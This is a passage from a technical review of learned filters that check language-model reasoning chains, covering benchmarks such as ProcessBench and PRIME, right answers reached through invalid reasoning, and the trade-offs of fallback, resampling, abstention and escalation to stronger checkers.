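Label quality may matter too. The mathematics filters learned from human step labels, and the step classifier got much worse when the researchers deliberately flipped some of those labels. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the steps for the other subjects, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of changing the labeller.

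The step-by-step verifier had a further disadvantage, because a critique could enter its training set only if every verdict up to the first error matched the labels. Critiques of long chains often failed this test, so the verifier trained mostly on shorter chains. It had about 94,000 critiques, compared with 172,000 for the whole-chain verifier.

The last explanation concerns chains that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. These make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, and the step-scoring filters did particularly badly on them. Lee and colleagues describe them as chains that recover from a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues used the same chains to test whether filters could locate the error, and the chains' labels don't distinguish those that correct the mistake from those that reach the right answer by luck.

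Lee and colleagues measured only whether filters predicted and selected right answers. Every chain in this group has a right answer, so a filter scores higher by accepting more of them. That is the correct measure if the aim is to get right answers, but if the aim is to verify the reasoning, many of those acceptances are mistakes, and the filter that scores worst may be the most useful.

The theory has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume in the first version of their paper that if the final step is correct, all the earlier steps are correct too. This rules out right answers with invalid chains.

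In one experiment, the whole-chain filters did much worse when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains, so the filters weren't relying on the final answer alone. However, steps from another chain may be much easier to detect than a subtle error.

Other work also suggests that the advantage of step scoring depends on the training data. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a step-scoring model trained with step labels only for mathematics consistently beat a whole-chain model on competition problems, but not on science questions or programming. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports consistent gains outside mathematics after training a step-scoring model to judge whether steps fit together, instead of whether each is correct on its own. These studies also measured success by final answers, so they don't establish which design is better at judging whether reasoning is sound.

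### Replacing the learned filter with a program

A simple program can sometimes replace a learned filter. For the letter-joining task, Wu and colleagues used a rule that a valid chain must contain the given words. This rule rejects a chain with "funny" in place of "fascinating", but would accept one with the right word and the wrong letter.

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, is much stricter. It can replace a learned filter when both the problem and the whole chain are in a formal language, as in some mathematics, logic and software verification. The checker tests every inference against fixed rules and rejects a proof with a missing step, even if the conclusion is true. It needs no training examples or score threshold. As with formal labels, someone still has to check the translation if the original problem was in ordinary language.

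## Testing whether the filter catches right answers with bad reasoning

Unlike a proof checker, a learned filter will sometimes accept a chain with a false or missing step. Anyone who uses such a filter to certify reasoning needs to know how often it accepts right answers with invalid chains. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, and can be high even when the filter accepts many of these chains.

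Suppose a test contains 1,000 chains with right answers, 100 of them invalid. The filter rejects 60 of the invalid chains and 90 of the 900 valid ones, so it misses 40% of the invalid chains and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones. Only 60 of its 150 rejections are correct, a precision of 40%. Of the 850 chains it accepts, 40 (4.7%) are invalid, compared with 10% before filtering.

The filter's accuracy on this test is 87%, lower than the 90% that a filter accepting everything would get. If the test also included 1,000 invalid chains with wrong answers and the filter rejected 950 of them, its accuracy would rise to 91% and it would catch 92% of all the invalid chains. It would still miss four in ten of the invalid chains with right answers.

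The test therefore has to use only chains that reach the right answer, and report false acceptances and false rejections separately. A combined score, such as the F1 of 0.693 for Mang and colleagues' rubric scorer, doesn't determine either rate. Kawabata and Sugawara's rationale accuracy only compares candidates, so it doesn't show whether the filter would accept a given chain. The test chains should also come from the generator that the filter will check, since filters miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes.

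### Base rates

Let b be the share of right-answer chains that are invalid, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of valid chains that it wrongly rejects. Then

precision = bc / [bc + (1 − b)f],

invalid share of accepted chains = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured b on four sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution, and the team added up to two more readers until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably has fewer borderline chains than a filter would meet in use.

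The table applies the imaginary filter's error rates (c = 60%, f = 10%) to the measured values of b.

| Problems | Right-answer chains that are invalid | Precision | Accepted chains that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 18% | 1.6% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 58% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 74% | 17% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 87% | 32% |

On harder problems, the filter's rejections are more often correct and its acceptances less often. On Omni-MATH, nearly a third of the chains it accepted would be invalid. Real filters also make more errors on harder problems, which would raise that figure.

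### Right answers in ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 step-scoring models on ProcessBench's 521 invalid chains with right answers. We can measure false rejections on the benchmark's 1,179 error-free chains. These all have right answers, because Zheng and colleagues removed the few wrong-answer solutions in which annotators found no error. The percentages below pool the published results across the four problem sets.

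| Filter | Invalid chains in which it located the error | Valid chains it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels | 4% | 5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% | 47% |
| Trained on human labels | 33% | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 7B filter | 56% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 72B filter | 66% | 14% |

The first filter accepts nearly all valid chains but rarely locates the error in an invalid one. Skywork-PRM-7B does badly on both measures, partly because Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave it the best score on GSM8K and then used that threshold on much harder problems. Even the best filter fails to locate the error in about a third of the invalid chains.

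The middle column counts a rejection of an invalid chain only when the filter identifies the faulty step, so the filters reject more invalid chains than the column shows. This strictness is useful for certification, because rejecting a chain for an imaginary fault is not evidence that the filter detected the real one.

The averages Zhang and colleagues publish are different because they give each problem set equal weight. GSM8K supplies 7 of the 521 chains but makes up a quarter of the average. Skywork-PRM-7B located the error in 4 of those 7, which raises its average to 27.8%, although it located only about 17% of all the errors.

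The published figures also let us check whether a right answer makes an error harder to find. Each cell gives the share of errors that were located, first for chains with wrong answers and then for chains with right answers.

| Training labels | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* completions | 21%, 10% | 8%, 4% | 5%, 1% |
| People | 48%, 50% | 37%, 32% | 31%, 28% |
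| Completions and a judge in agreement (7B) | 68%, 68% | 58%, 48% | 55%, 56% |

The filter trained on completion labels finds at most half as many errors when the answer is right as when it is wrong. The gap is small or absent for the other two filters, except on OlympiadBench. This fits with how completion labels tend to mark faulty steps as correct in chains that reach the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues found another sign that some filters rely on the answer. They checked which step scored lowest in the solutions that each filter ranked first out of eight. For four of the filters, including Skywork-PRM-7B, it was the last step in more than 40% of cases. The last step usually contains the final answer, so a low score there may depend more on the answer than on the reasoning.

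These filters date from 2024 and early 2025 but are not obsolete. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that Zhang and colleagues' filter was still the strongest overall on ProcessBench among the models it compared, although the paper's own method did better on MATH.

### Scores that cover all chains

Many published scores combine chains with right and wrong final answers. On PRMBench, for example, Zhang and colleagues' smaller filter (Qwen-PRM-7B) accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of incorrect ones before Agrawal and colleagues retrained it. The corresponding rates were 96% and 21% for ReasonEval-7B, and 83% and 58% for GPT-4o. These figures cover all chains, so they don't measure how often the filters catch right answers with invalid reasoning.

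An imbalance between correct and incorrect steps can make a filter look better than it is. If 73% of steps are correct, as in Lightman and colleagues' data, a filter with Qwen-PRM-7B's error rates would judge about 78% of steps correctly while missing more than two-thirds of the incorrect ones.

Sampling more chains doesn't solve this. Agrawal and colleagues consider a filter that accepts every valid chain and a share α of the invalid ones. If a share p of the generator's chains are valid, a chain chosen from those the filter accepts is valid with probability

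p / [p + (1 − p)α].

The chance that the chosen chain is valid doesn't depend on the number of samples. If half of the right-answer chains are valid and the filter accepts 40% of the invalid ones, the chosen chain will be valid 71% of the time. False rejections are less harmful here, because another valid chain will eventually pass.

### PRIME: similar scores, very different filters

*PRIME* extends the test to physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. The team started with more than 7 million textbook and examination problems, selected those with reliable reference answers, and had a range of models solve them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then judged each solution eight times. The team kept only the solutions that received split verdicts, and 18 experts labelled the answer and the reasoning in about 2,530 of them.

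About 17% of these solutions (429, judging from the published percentages) have a right answer and an invalid chain. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Filter | Correct on all solutions | Correct on the 429 | Correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73% | 5% | 87% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 74% | 9% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 22% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 29% | 87% |
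| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 37% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 46% | 89% |

These filters are almost equally good on the rest of the solutions. They differ mainly on the 429, where the best catches about ten times as many invalid chains as the worst, but their overall scores are only 9 points apart. A program that recognised right answers perfectly but did not check the reasoning would catch none of the 429 and still score about 83% overall, higher than any filter in the table.

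The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two. Their developers built them to compare an answer with a reference, and the PRIME team ran them with their official instructions, whereas the general-purpose models were prompted to give separate verdicts on the reasoning and the answer. The result for GPT-OSS-120B is also hard to interpret. The selection removed every chain that it always caught or always missed, so its results on the remaining chains were bound to be close to chance.

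The published results on the 429 don't include the strongest models, but we can use those models' overall scores to work out the minimum number they caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 88.6%. Even if it made no mistakes elsewhere, it must have caught at least 140 of the 429 to reach that score, and it probably caught many more.

### Planting the error

Finding natural examples of right answers with bad reasoning takes expert labour, so some researchers construct their own. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) told ten models to answer questions correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that it was wrong. They then showed each model its own response and asked whether the response combined a right answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

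On average, the models answered yes in 79% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did so every time, but GPT-5 only 47% of the time. In a companion test with explanations meant to be correct, the models recognised them as correct 83% of the time. They did worst on explanations meant to be incomplete, which they recognised only 46% of the time. This is a concern because missing justification is one of the most common faults in real chains.

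None of these figures is a true accuracy, since the test has no independent labels. If a model accidentally wrote a sound explanation when it should have written a flawed one, "no" was the right verdict. The expected verdict is also "yes" in all three tests, so a model that always agreed would get a perfect score. GPT-4o's perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to agree, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate that tendency from accurate judgment. Asking the same question about a mixture of valid and invalid chains would avoid this problem.

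In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) used 400 questions that require facts from several passages. For each question, they gave a DeepSeek model the passages, a proposed answer and a chain, and varied only the chain. In some versions, another model had swapped a name, date or place in the chain, or made it point to a different answer. In others, it had only reworded the chain.

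When the verifier was told to check the reasoning, these errors changed its verdict in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of error, while rewording changed it in 1% to 4%. When the verifier was told to check only whether the answer was supported, the errors changed its verdict in 10% to 22% of cases.

Asking for separate verdicts on the answer and the reasoning made an even bigger difference. When Zhang and Wu did this on 100 questions from one dataset, HotpotQA, the verifier rejected the reasoning in 88% or 89% of the altered chains, depending on the kind of error, and still accepted all the unaltered ones. With a single verdict, it had rejected only 34% or 35% of the altered chains. The model could evidently detect most of the errors, but when it gave a single verdict, it often accepted the response because the answer was supported.

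Planted errors of this kind are probably easier to find than natural ones, because a swapped name contradicts a passage the verifier was given, while a faulty derivation may not contradict anything it can look up. Some of the proposed answers were also wrong, and when people checked 48 of the altered chains, they found that six did not contain a proper error.

### Errors that leave no mark in the chain

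*Detection Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested a detector that mainly checks whether a chain is internally consistent. The detector verifies the equations with a computer algebra program and checks whether the chain uses the numbers in the question, whether each value has a source, and whether the chain computes what the question asks for. The chains came from Llama-2 7B, which got 72% of the GSM8K test questions wrong.

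Only 32.9% of the wrong-answer chains contained a false equation. In the rest, all the stated arithmetic was true, and many of these chains carried out a wrong plan correctly, like the one that multiplied the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. The detector flagged 12% of the chains with wrong plans and 18.3% of the chains with right answers, so among these two groups, a flagged chain was more likely to have the right answer than an unflagged one.

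These results come from one weak model, and they concern wrong answers. The detector also had no real understanding of the question. A language model given the question can detect that the problem doesn't require multiplying those two numbers, so the results don't set a limit on learned filters. But they do mean that a filter has to check whether the plan suits the problem, which requires a rough method for solving it.

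The paper's second method tests a plan by turning the chain into a small program, changing one quantity in the question and running the program again. It then gives the generator the new question and compares the two answers. When they matched, the original answer was right 60.6% of the time, against 31.6% for all the chains tested. A mismatch was weaker evidence, since it also occurred for 45.5% of the chains with right answers. The generator often got the new question wrong, which produced a mismatch even if the chain was sound. The answers can also match when the chain is faulty, if the generator repeats the same mistake on the new question.

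In a version of this test, the paper compared each program's output on 1,500 training chains with the true answer to the changed question, calculated from the reference solution. When a chain's original answer was right, its program gave the true new answer 77.9% of the time. Some of the remaining 22% presumably reached the original answer by a method that works only for the original numbers, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64. Others may have been valid chains that were translated badly into programs, for example by confusing two quantities with the same value. The 22% therefore doesn't measure how often the reasoning was invalid, but those chains would be a good place to look for examples.

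All of these methods need the reasoning to be on the page.

### Requiring a reason to accept

Most filters accept a chain unless they find something wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) instead rejects a proof unless a language model can justify its steps. The model tries to write a fuller derivation of each step and must list what it takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from outside sources and what is trivial background. It must support every outside result with a citation or its own proof.

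Each step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" only if the fuller derivation succeeds. The model can mark a step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific error, which it then re-examines to check that it is more than a quibble. The system accepts the proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, so an unresolved gap is enough for rejection.

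Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, 10 of them invalid. A single prompt that asked a model to assess the whole proof caught 8 of the 10. The two it missed made false claims from unfamiliar areas of mathematics look rigorous. The step-by-step method rejected all 10, but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. In one of those three, it did not assume that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted.

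This is close to the test needed to certify proofs, because the conclusion is often known in advance and only the reasoning is in doubt. But the sample is very small. A method that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Three rejections out of 11 is also a high rate, although someone checking a new theorem might rather explain a convention than publish a false proof.

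### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A filter can also reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from judges that compare two responses rather than filters that check a reasoning chain, but the problem is similar.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a judge's reasons match those of human experts. They broke each expert's explanation into separate points, usually three to seven, and had the judge list five reasons. Another model then matched the reasons to the points, using each reason at most once. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the expert's points that the judge's reasons cover.

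In one example, the task was to write advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, among other reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 checked the length, noticed the missing name, and covered three of the experts' four points. o3-mini covered none of them, and praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the text's length.

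The two models were also about equally accurate across the benchmark, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 for consistency. A judge can have good reasons that the expert didn't mention, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. It would help to know how well two experts match each other on the same measure.

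*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models judging two responses correctly chose the better one but missed the decisive difference between them. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the better response about equally often (74.7% and 74.1%). But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The rate was 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro figure may be unreliable because that model also wrote the reference reasons and graded the results.

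Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts didn't reliably reduce the share of those verdicts that had wrong reasons. After such training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose slightly to 75.5%, but that share also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the share hardly changed. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the 14B model only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, the share fell to 29.2% and accuracy rose to 76.3%. A judge trained only on verdicts therefore has the same weakness as a filter trained only on answer labels.

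## What to do with a rejected chain, and what it does for final answers

After a filter rejects a chain, the system can answer the question without a chain, sample another chain, decline to answer, or pass the case to a slower and more reliable checker. The best choice depends on how well each option works on the rejected questions, which are usually harder than the rest.

How to handle a rejected chain also depends on the aim. A direct answer can protect the user from a misleading chain, but it includes no reasoning to certify. Someone who needs sound reasoning has to get it from another chain or another checker, or go without an answer.

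### Answering without a chain

Wu and colleagues tested this fallback with small T5 models of 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. Their three tasks were ScienceQA, the letter-joining task, and ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options each. The job-application question in the first section came from ECQA.

The table gives the percentage of right answers under each policy. The random policy chooses between the chain and a direct answer by chance.

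| Task and model | Always use the chain | Never use it | Choose at random | Use the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, small | 66.37 | 71.54 | 68.76 | 69.55 |
| ScienceQA, mid-sized | 79.32 | 83.09 | 81.61 | 83.45 |
| ScienceQA, large | 84.98 | 86.53 | 86.09 | 87.24 |
| ECQA, mid-sized | 54.95 | 58.07 | – | 58.48 |
| Letter-joining, mid-sized | 76.80 | 64.22 | – | 80.06 |

Filtering the chains always did better than using all of them. But on ScienceQA and ECQA, these models were more accurate when they wrote no chain, which makes direct answers the harder baseline. The filter's gains over direct answers were small: 0.71 points for the large model, 0.36 for the mid-sized one, and 0.41 on ECQA, which is 5 questions out of 1,221. The small model did about 2 points worse with the filter than with direct answers.

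Letter-joining was the only task on which chains helped. It also had the largest gain, 3.26 points, over the better of the two simple policies. That gain came from a hand-written rule that a chain must contain the given words. A chain that breaks this rule usually has a wrong letter, so falling back to the direct answer helped even though direct answers were right only 64% of the time.

### Where the 96 questions came from

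We can work out what happened to all 4,241 test questions from the published figures for the large ScienceQA model. Always using the chain would give about 3,604 right answers. The filter accepted 80.07% of the chains that led to right answers and rejected 78.17% of the 637 that led to wrong ones. Wu and colleagues also counted the system's errors and checked whether the other method would have avoided each one. The remaining entries in the table follow by subtraction.

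| | Chain accepted | Chain rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both the chain's answer and the direct answer right | 2,817 | 595 |
| Only the chain's answer right | 68 | 124 |
| Only the direct answer right | 38 | 220 |
| Both wrong | 102 | 277 |
| Total | 3,025 | 1,216 |

About 95% of the accepted chains gave the right answer. The filter rejected the chains for 1,216 questions. Answering those questions directly got about 815 right, while the chains would have got about 719, so the filter gained about 96 right answers over always using the chain. It also gained 30 over always answering directly, because the accepted chains got that many more questions right than direct answers would have.

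In general, if a filter accepts A chains and rejects R, then

gain over always using the chain = R × (direct accuracy − chain accuracy) on the rejected questions,

gain over never using it = A × (chain accuracy − direct accuracy) on the accepted questions.

A filter is worth having only if it beats random choice among chains and the chains it accepts are more accurate than direct answers to the same questions. The small model's filter beat random choice by 0.79 points, so it separated good chains from bad to some extent. But the chains it accepted were still less accurate than direct answers, because the generator was too weak for the filter to make up the difference.

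The gain of 30 questions is less secure than the gain of 96. The chain and the direct answer differed in correctness on 106 accepted questions, and a split of 68 to 38 is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions. But Wu and colleagues publish only one result for each system and don't report how much results vary between training runs. Differences in training can change scores by far more than 0.71 points. Their mid-sized model scored 83% on direct answers, while the original ScienceQA paper reported 70% for the same model. Wu and colleagues reran the experiment to check their figure, and attribute the gap to details such as training time and the form of the answer.

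The comparison may also favour the filter slightly. The system's answerer learned both to answer directly and to read answers from chains, while the baseline learned only to answer directly. If the extra training improved the answerer's direct answers, filtering does not account for all of the 30 questions.

### Over-rejection and the 91% ceiling

Of the 1,216 rejected chains, 719 (59%) led to the right answer. In 595 of these false rejections, the direct answer was also right, so the rejection did no harm. The other 124 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. False acceptances led to only 38 wrong answers that the direct answer would have avoided, because the direct answer was usually wrong too when the filter accepted a chain with a wrong answer. Over-rejection therefore did more harm in this system.

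Part of the over-rejection may come from the training set, which Wu and colleagues balanced by adding negatives from a weaker reasoner. If half the training chains were negatives, a chain that scores 0.5 is equally typical of both classes. But 85% of the large model's test chains led to right answers, so a chain with that score would still lead to a right answer about 85% of the time. A lower threshold would accept more of these chains, along with more wrong ones, but the published results cover only one threshold.

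Most of the filter's 719 rejections of right-answer chains were probably mistakes under either aim, because most of those chains probably had valid reasoning. Human readers found invalid reasoning in 4% of their sample of 50. At that rate, about 144 of this model's 3,604 right-answer chains would be invalid. Even if the filter had rejected all 144, about 575 of the 719 would be valid. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

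No filter could make this system perfect, because both methods failed on 379 questions (102 + 277). A filter that always chose the better method for each question would reach about 91% accuracy, compared with 87.24% for the actual filter. For the mid-sized model, the limit is about 89%. Raising these limits requires a better generator or a better fallback.

### Sampling another chain

Another option is to keep sampling until the filter accepts a chain. Each extra sample is another chance for the generator to be right, but also for the filter to accept a mistake.

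Let p be the share of good samples, α the false-acceptance rate and β the false-rejection rate. "Good" can mean that the answer is right or that the chain is valid, as long as all three numbers use the same meaning. Each sample then passes the filter with probability

s = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general formula for this kind of system. With one generator and up to N samples, the probability of ending up with a good one is

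[p(1 − β)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The second factor is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the chance that a sample that has passed is good, and it stays the same however many samples the system draws. If the filter makes no false rejections, this limit becomes

p / [p + (1 − p)α],

the formula from Agrawal and colleagues in the previous section.

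Suppose 30% of samples have the right answer and the filter accepts 20% of the wrong ones. If the filter never rejects a right answer, final accuracy can reach at most 68%, however many samples are drawn. If it also rejects 30% of the right ones, the limit falls to 60%. Accuracy is then 53% with five samples and 59% with ten, and further sampling adds almost nothing. There is a 97% chance that at least one of ten samples is right, so the filter causes nearly all the remaining failures.

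The example also shows an exception to Agrawal and colleagues' claim that false rejections only slow the system down, while false acceptances limit its accuracy. Their proof of the claim about false rejections assumes that the filter never accepts a bad sample. Every learned filter will sometimes accept one, and then false rejections lower the limit too, because they remove good samples from the accepted group and leave the bad ones in.

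Questions also differ in difficulty. In the data Iyengar used, Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On such problems, nearly every chain the filter accepts is wrong. The limit is 16% when p is 5% and the error rates are the same as before.

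Extra attempts can do harm when wrong answers are heavily penalized. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −C, and no answer scores 0, accepting an answer raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above C/(1 + C), which is 50% when C is 1 and 80% when C is 4. Easy questions tend to get an accepted chain within a few attempts, so the questions still open after many rejections are mostly hard ones, whose answers have a chance of being right below this threshold.

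Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming problems. They generated 200 programs for each problem and accepted the first to pass a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it worked. Even when computing was treated as free, the best maximum number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models with a heavy penalty for wrong answers, it could be zero, meaning the system did best by not attempting the problem. These filters were test suites, not trained models, but the argument applies to any filter that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

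A system also needs a rule for when the filter rejects everything. Iyengar's formula counts this as a failure, while Zhou and colleagues used all 64 samples instead. In their tests, filtering helped weak and middling generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without filtering and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. For strong generators, the gains were at most about 10 points, and replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter filter made little difference. This fits their finding that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect.

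### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) uses a standard method, Chow's rule, to decide when to do so. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for declining, the system declines whenever its best available answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less of being right. With λ at 0.3, it answers only when that probability is above 70%.

Wu and colleagues' system never declines to answer, but their figures show what would have happened if it had. If the large model had answered only the 3,025 questions with accepted chains, 95% of its answers would have been right, up from 87%. But it would have left 29% of the questions unanswered, including 815 that it answered correctly without a chain. Direct answers to the rejected questions were right 67% of the time, so declining them all makes sense only if a missing answer is less than a third as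 bad as a wrong one. On a test that counts a missing answer as wrong, the score would have dropped to 68%.

A model can also abandon a chain before finishing it. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model stops writing at any point where the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for declining to answer. This avoids finishing chains that are unlikely to succeed, but it requires estimating the value of an incomplete chain, which is itself difficult.

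### Paying for a better check

The last option is to pass uncertain cases to a more reliable checker, such as a human expert. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when this is worth the cost. They assume at first that the cheap filter's score W is calibrated, so that 70% of the responses that score 0.7 are correct. If a strong check costs 1, accepting a wrong response costs a and rejecting a correct one costs b, the expected costs are

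- a(1 − W) for accepting without a check,
- bW for rejecting without a check,
- 1 for the strong check.

The best policy chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. With a = 10 and b = 5, the system accepts chains scored above 0.9, rejects those below 0.2 and checks those in between. If a check carried a loss of 4 instead of 1, the system would never use it, because either accepting or rejecting would always have a lower expected loss.

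Calibration alone doesn't make the filter useful. A filter that gave every response the same score, equal to the overall share of correct responses, would be calibrated but couldn't tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The filter reduces the need for strong checks by giving scores near 0 or 1, which are decisive enough to accept or reject a response without one.

The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues tested starts with two thresholds and adjusts them using the results of the strong checks, without assuming that the filter is calibrated. It also sends a few randomly chosen confident cases to the strong checker, because otherwise it couldn't detect mistakes that the filter confidently accepts.

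| Task | Policy | Right answers | Strong checks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Cheap filter only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Sudoku | Two thresholds | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Sudoku | Check everything | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Hardest MATH problems | Two thresholds | 60% | 2 |
| Hardest MATH problems | Check everything | 63.5% | 2.8 |

In Sudoku, where the system judged one digit at a time, the two thresholds removed 46% of the strong checks and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the hardest MATH problems, they removed about 29% and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, because the weaker filter's scores were less decisive.

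A human checker who reads the reasoning could catch a right answer with an invalid chain, which makes this option well suited to certification. But the checker has to receive the case first. If the learned filter gives high scores to invalid chains that reach right answers, as one trained on answer labels probably would, most will pass without a check. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the average error rate over all cases, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge. The rate could be much higher for one type of case.

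The second checker also has to make different mistakes from the first. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among such judges can even lower the share of right answers among those accepted, compared with using one judge. This happens whenever voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a majority of several judges accepts 90% and 50%. If half the answers are right, the share falls from 67% to 64%, because voting raises acceptances of right answers by an eighth and of wrong answers by a quarter. Iyengar found that voting lowered the share on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

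### Choosing the best of several chains

Best-of-N selection needs no fallback, because the system always returns the chain with the highest score. The limit on resampling still applies if the filter can only accept or reject. Iyengar shows that with graded scores, the limit is instead the share of right answers among the highest-scoring chains, which can be higher or lower than the average for accepted chains. As N grows, the result depends more on the few chains the filter scores highest, so a small group of bad chains with top scores can greatly reduce accuracy.

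Kawabata and Sugawara used best-of-five selection to test whether the higher rationale accuracy of their tournament-trained filters also led to more right answers. The table compares them with filters trained on ordinary answer labels.

| Questions | Gain in rationale accuracy | Right answers, answer labels | Right answers, tournament | Gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 14.15 points | 52.40% | 54.75% | 2.35 points |
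| DROP | 4.88 points | 45.80% | 46.90% | 1.10 points |
| StrategyQA | 8.83 points | 67.10% | 67.25% | 0.15 points |

On StrategyQA, the gain is one more right answer out of 687 questions. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute this to a weak link between the quality of a chain and the correctness of its answer. Most right answers on StrategyQA have invalid chains, so a filter that learns to prefer valid chains will often replace a right answer that has an invalid chain with one that has a valid chain, which improves the reasoning the user gets but not the score.

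Selection can also produce more right answers without reducing the share that rest on bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues had people check the solutions that reward models selected from up to 256 samples for competition problems. Automatic accuracy, which compares only the final answer, and human-checked accuracy, which also requires sound reasoning, generally both rose with the number of samples. But the gap between them persisted at every number of samples, and also when a step-scoring model guided the search one step at a time.

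The study also measured pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is right. People often treat this as the score a perfect filter could reach. When scored automatically, pass@N was far above best-of-N, which suggests that a better filter could help a great deal. The gap was much smaller when people checked the reasoning. On many of the extra problems, then, the generator had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning, so a filter had no valid chain to select. The study did not include models that produce very long chains, so the gap may differ for current reasoning models.

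### Why answer accuracy misses the benefit

Rejecting an invalid chain that reaches the right answer cannot raise measured accuracy on that question, and it may lower it. The system would have scored a point by accepting the chain, but after a rejection it scores only if the fallback is also right. If the fallback is right with probability d, the rejection changes the expected score by d − 1, which is at most zero.

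In the ScienceQA results, when the filter rejected a chain with a right answer, the direct answer was wrong in 124 of 719 cases, or 17%. If the same rate applied to right answers with invalid chains, a filter that caught 100 of them would score about 17 questions lower than one that missed them all.

With a weak generator, a perfect judge of reasoning could score worse than no filter. Take Llama-2's 59% accuracy on StrategyQA, of which 11 points came from valid chains and 48 from invalid ones. Suppose the fallback is no better than tossing a coin:

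- A filter that accepts exactly the right answers, regardless of the reasoning, raises accuracy to about 80%.
- A filter that accepts exactly the valid chains lowers it to about 56%.

The second filter makes no mistakes about reasoning, but it sends 48% of the questions from a right answer to a coin toss.

Weighted voting, which Wang et al. and Agrawal et al. both used, can have the same effect. The system adds up the filter's scores for the chains that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three chains reach the right answer, one valid with a score of 0.9 and two invalid with scores of 0.6 each, while two chains reach the same wrong answer with scores of 0.7 each. The right answer wins by 2.1 to 1.4. If the filter judged the two invalid chains more accurately and scored them 0.1 each, the right answer would lose by 1.4 to 1.1.

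A filter that learns to recognise faulty reasoning can still improve accuracy on other questions, where the faulty steps lead to wrong answers. All of the gain comes from rejecting those wrong answers, and rejecting right answers along with them can only reduce it. Accuracy can therefore rise whether the filter catches most of the right answers with invalid chains or none of them.

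## Using the filter to select training data and to reward reasoning

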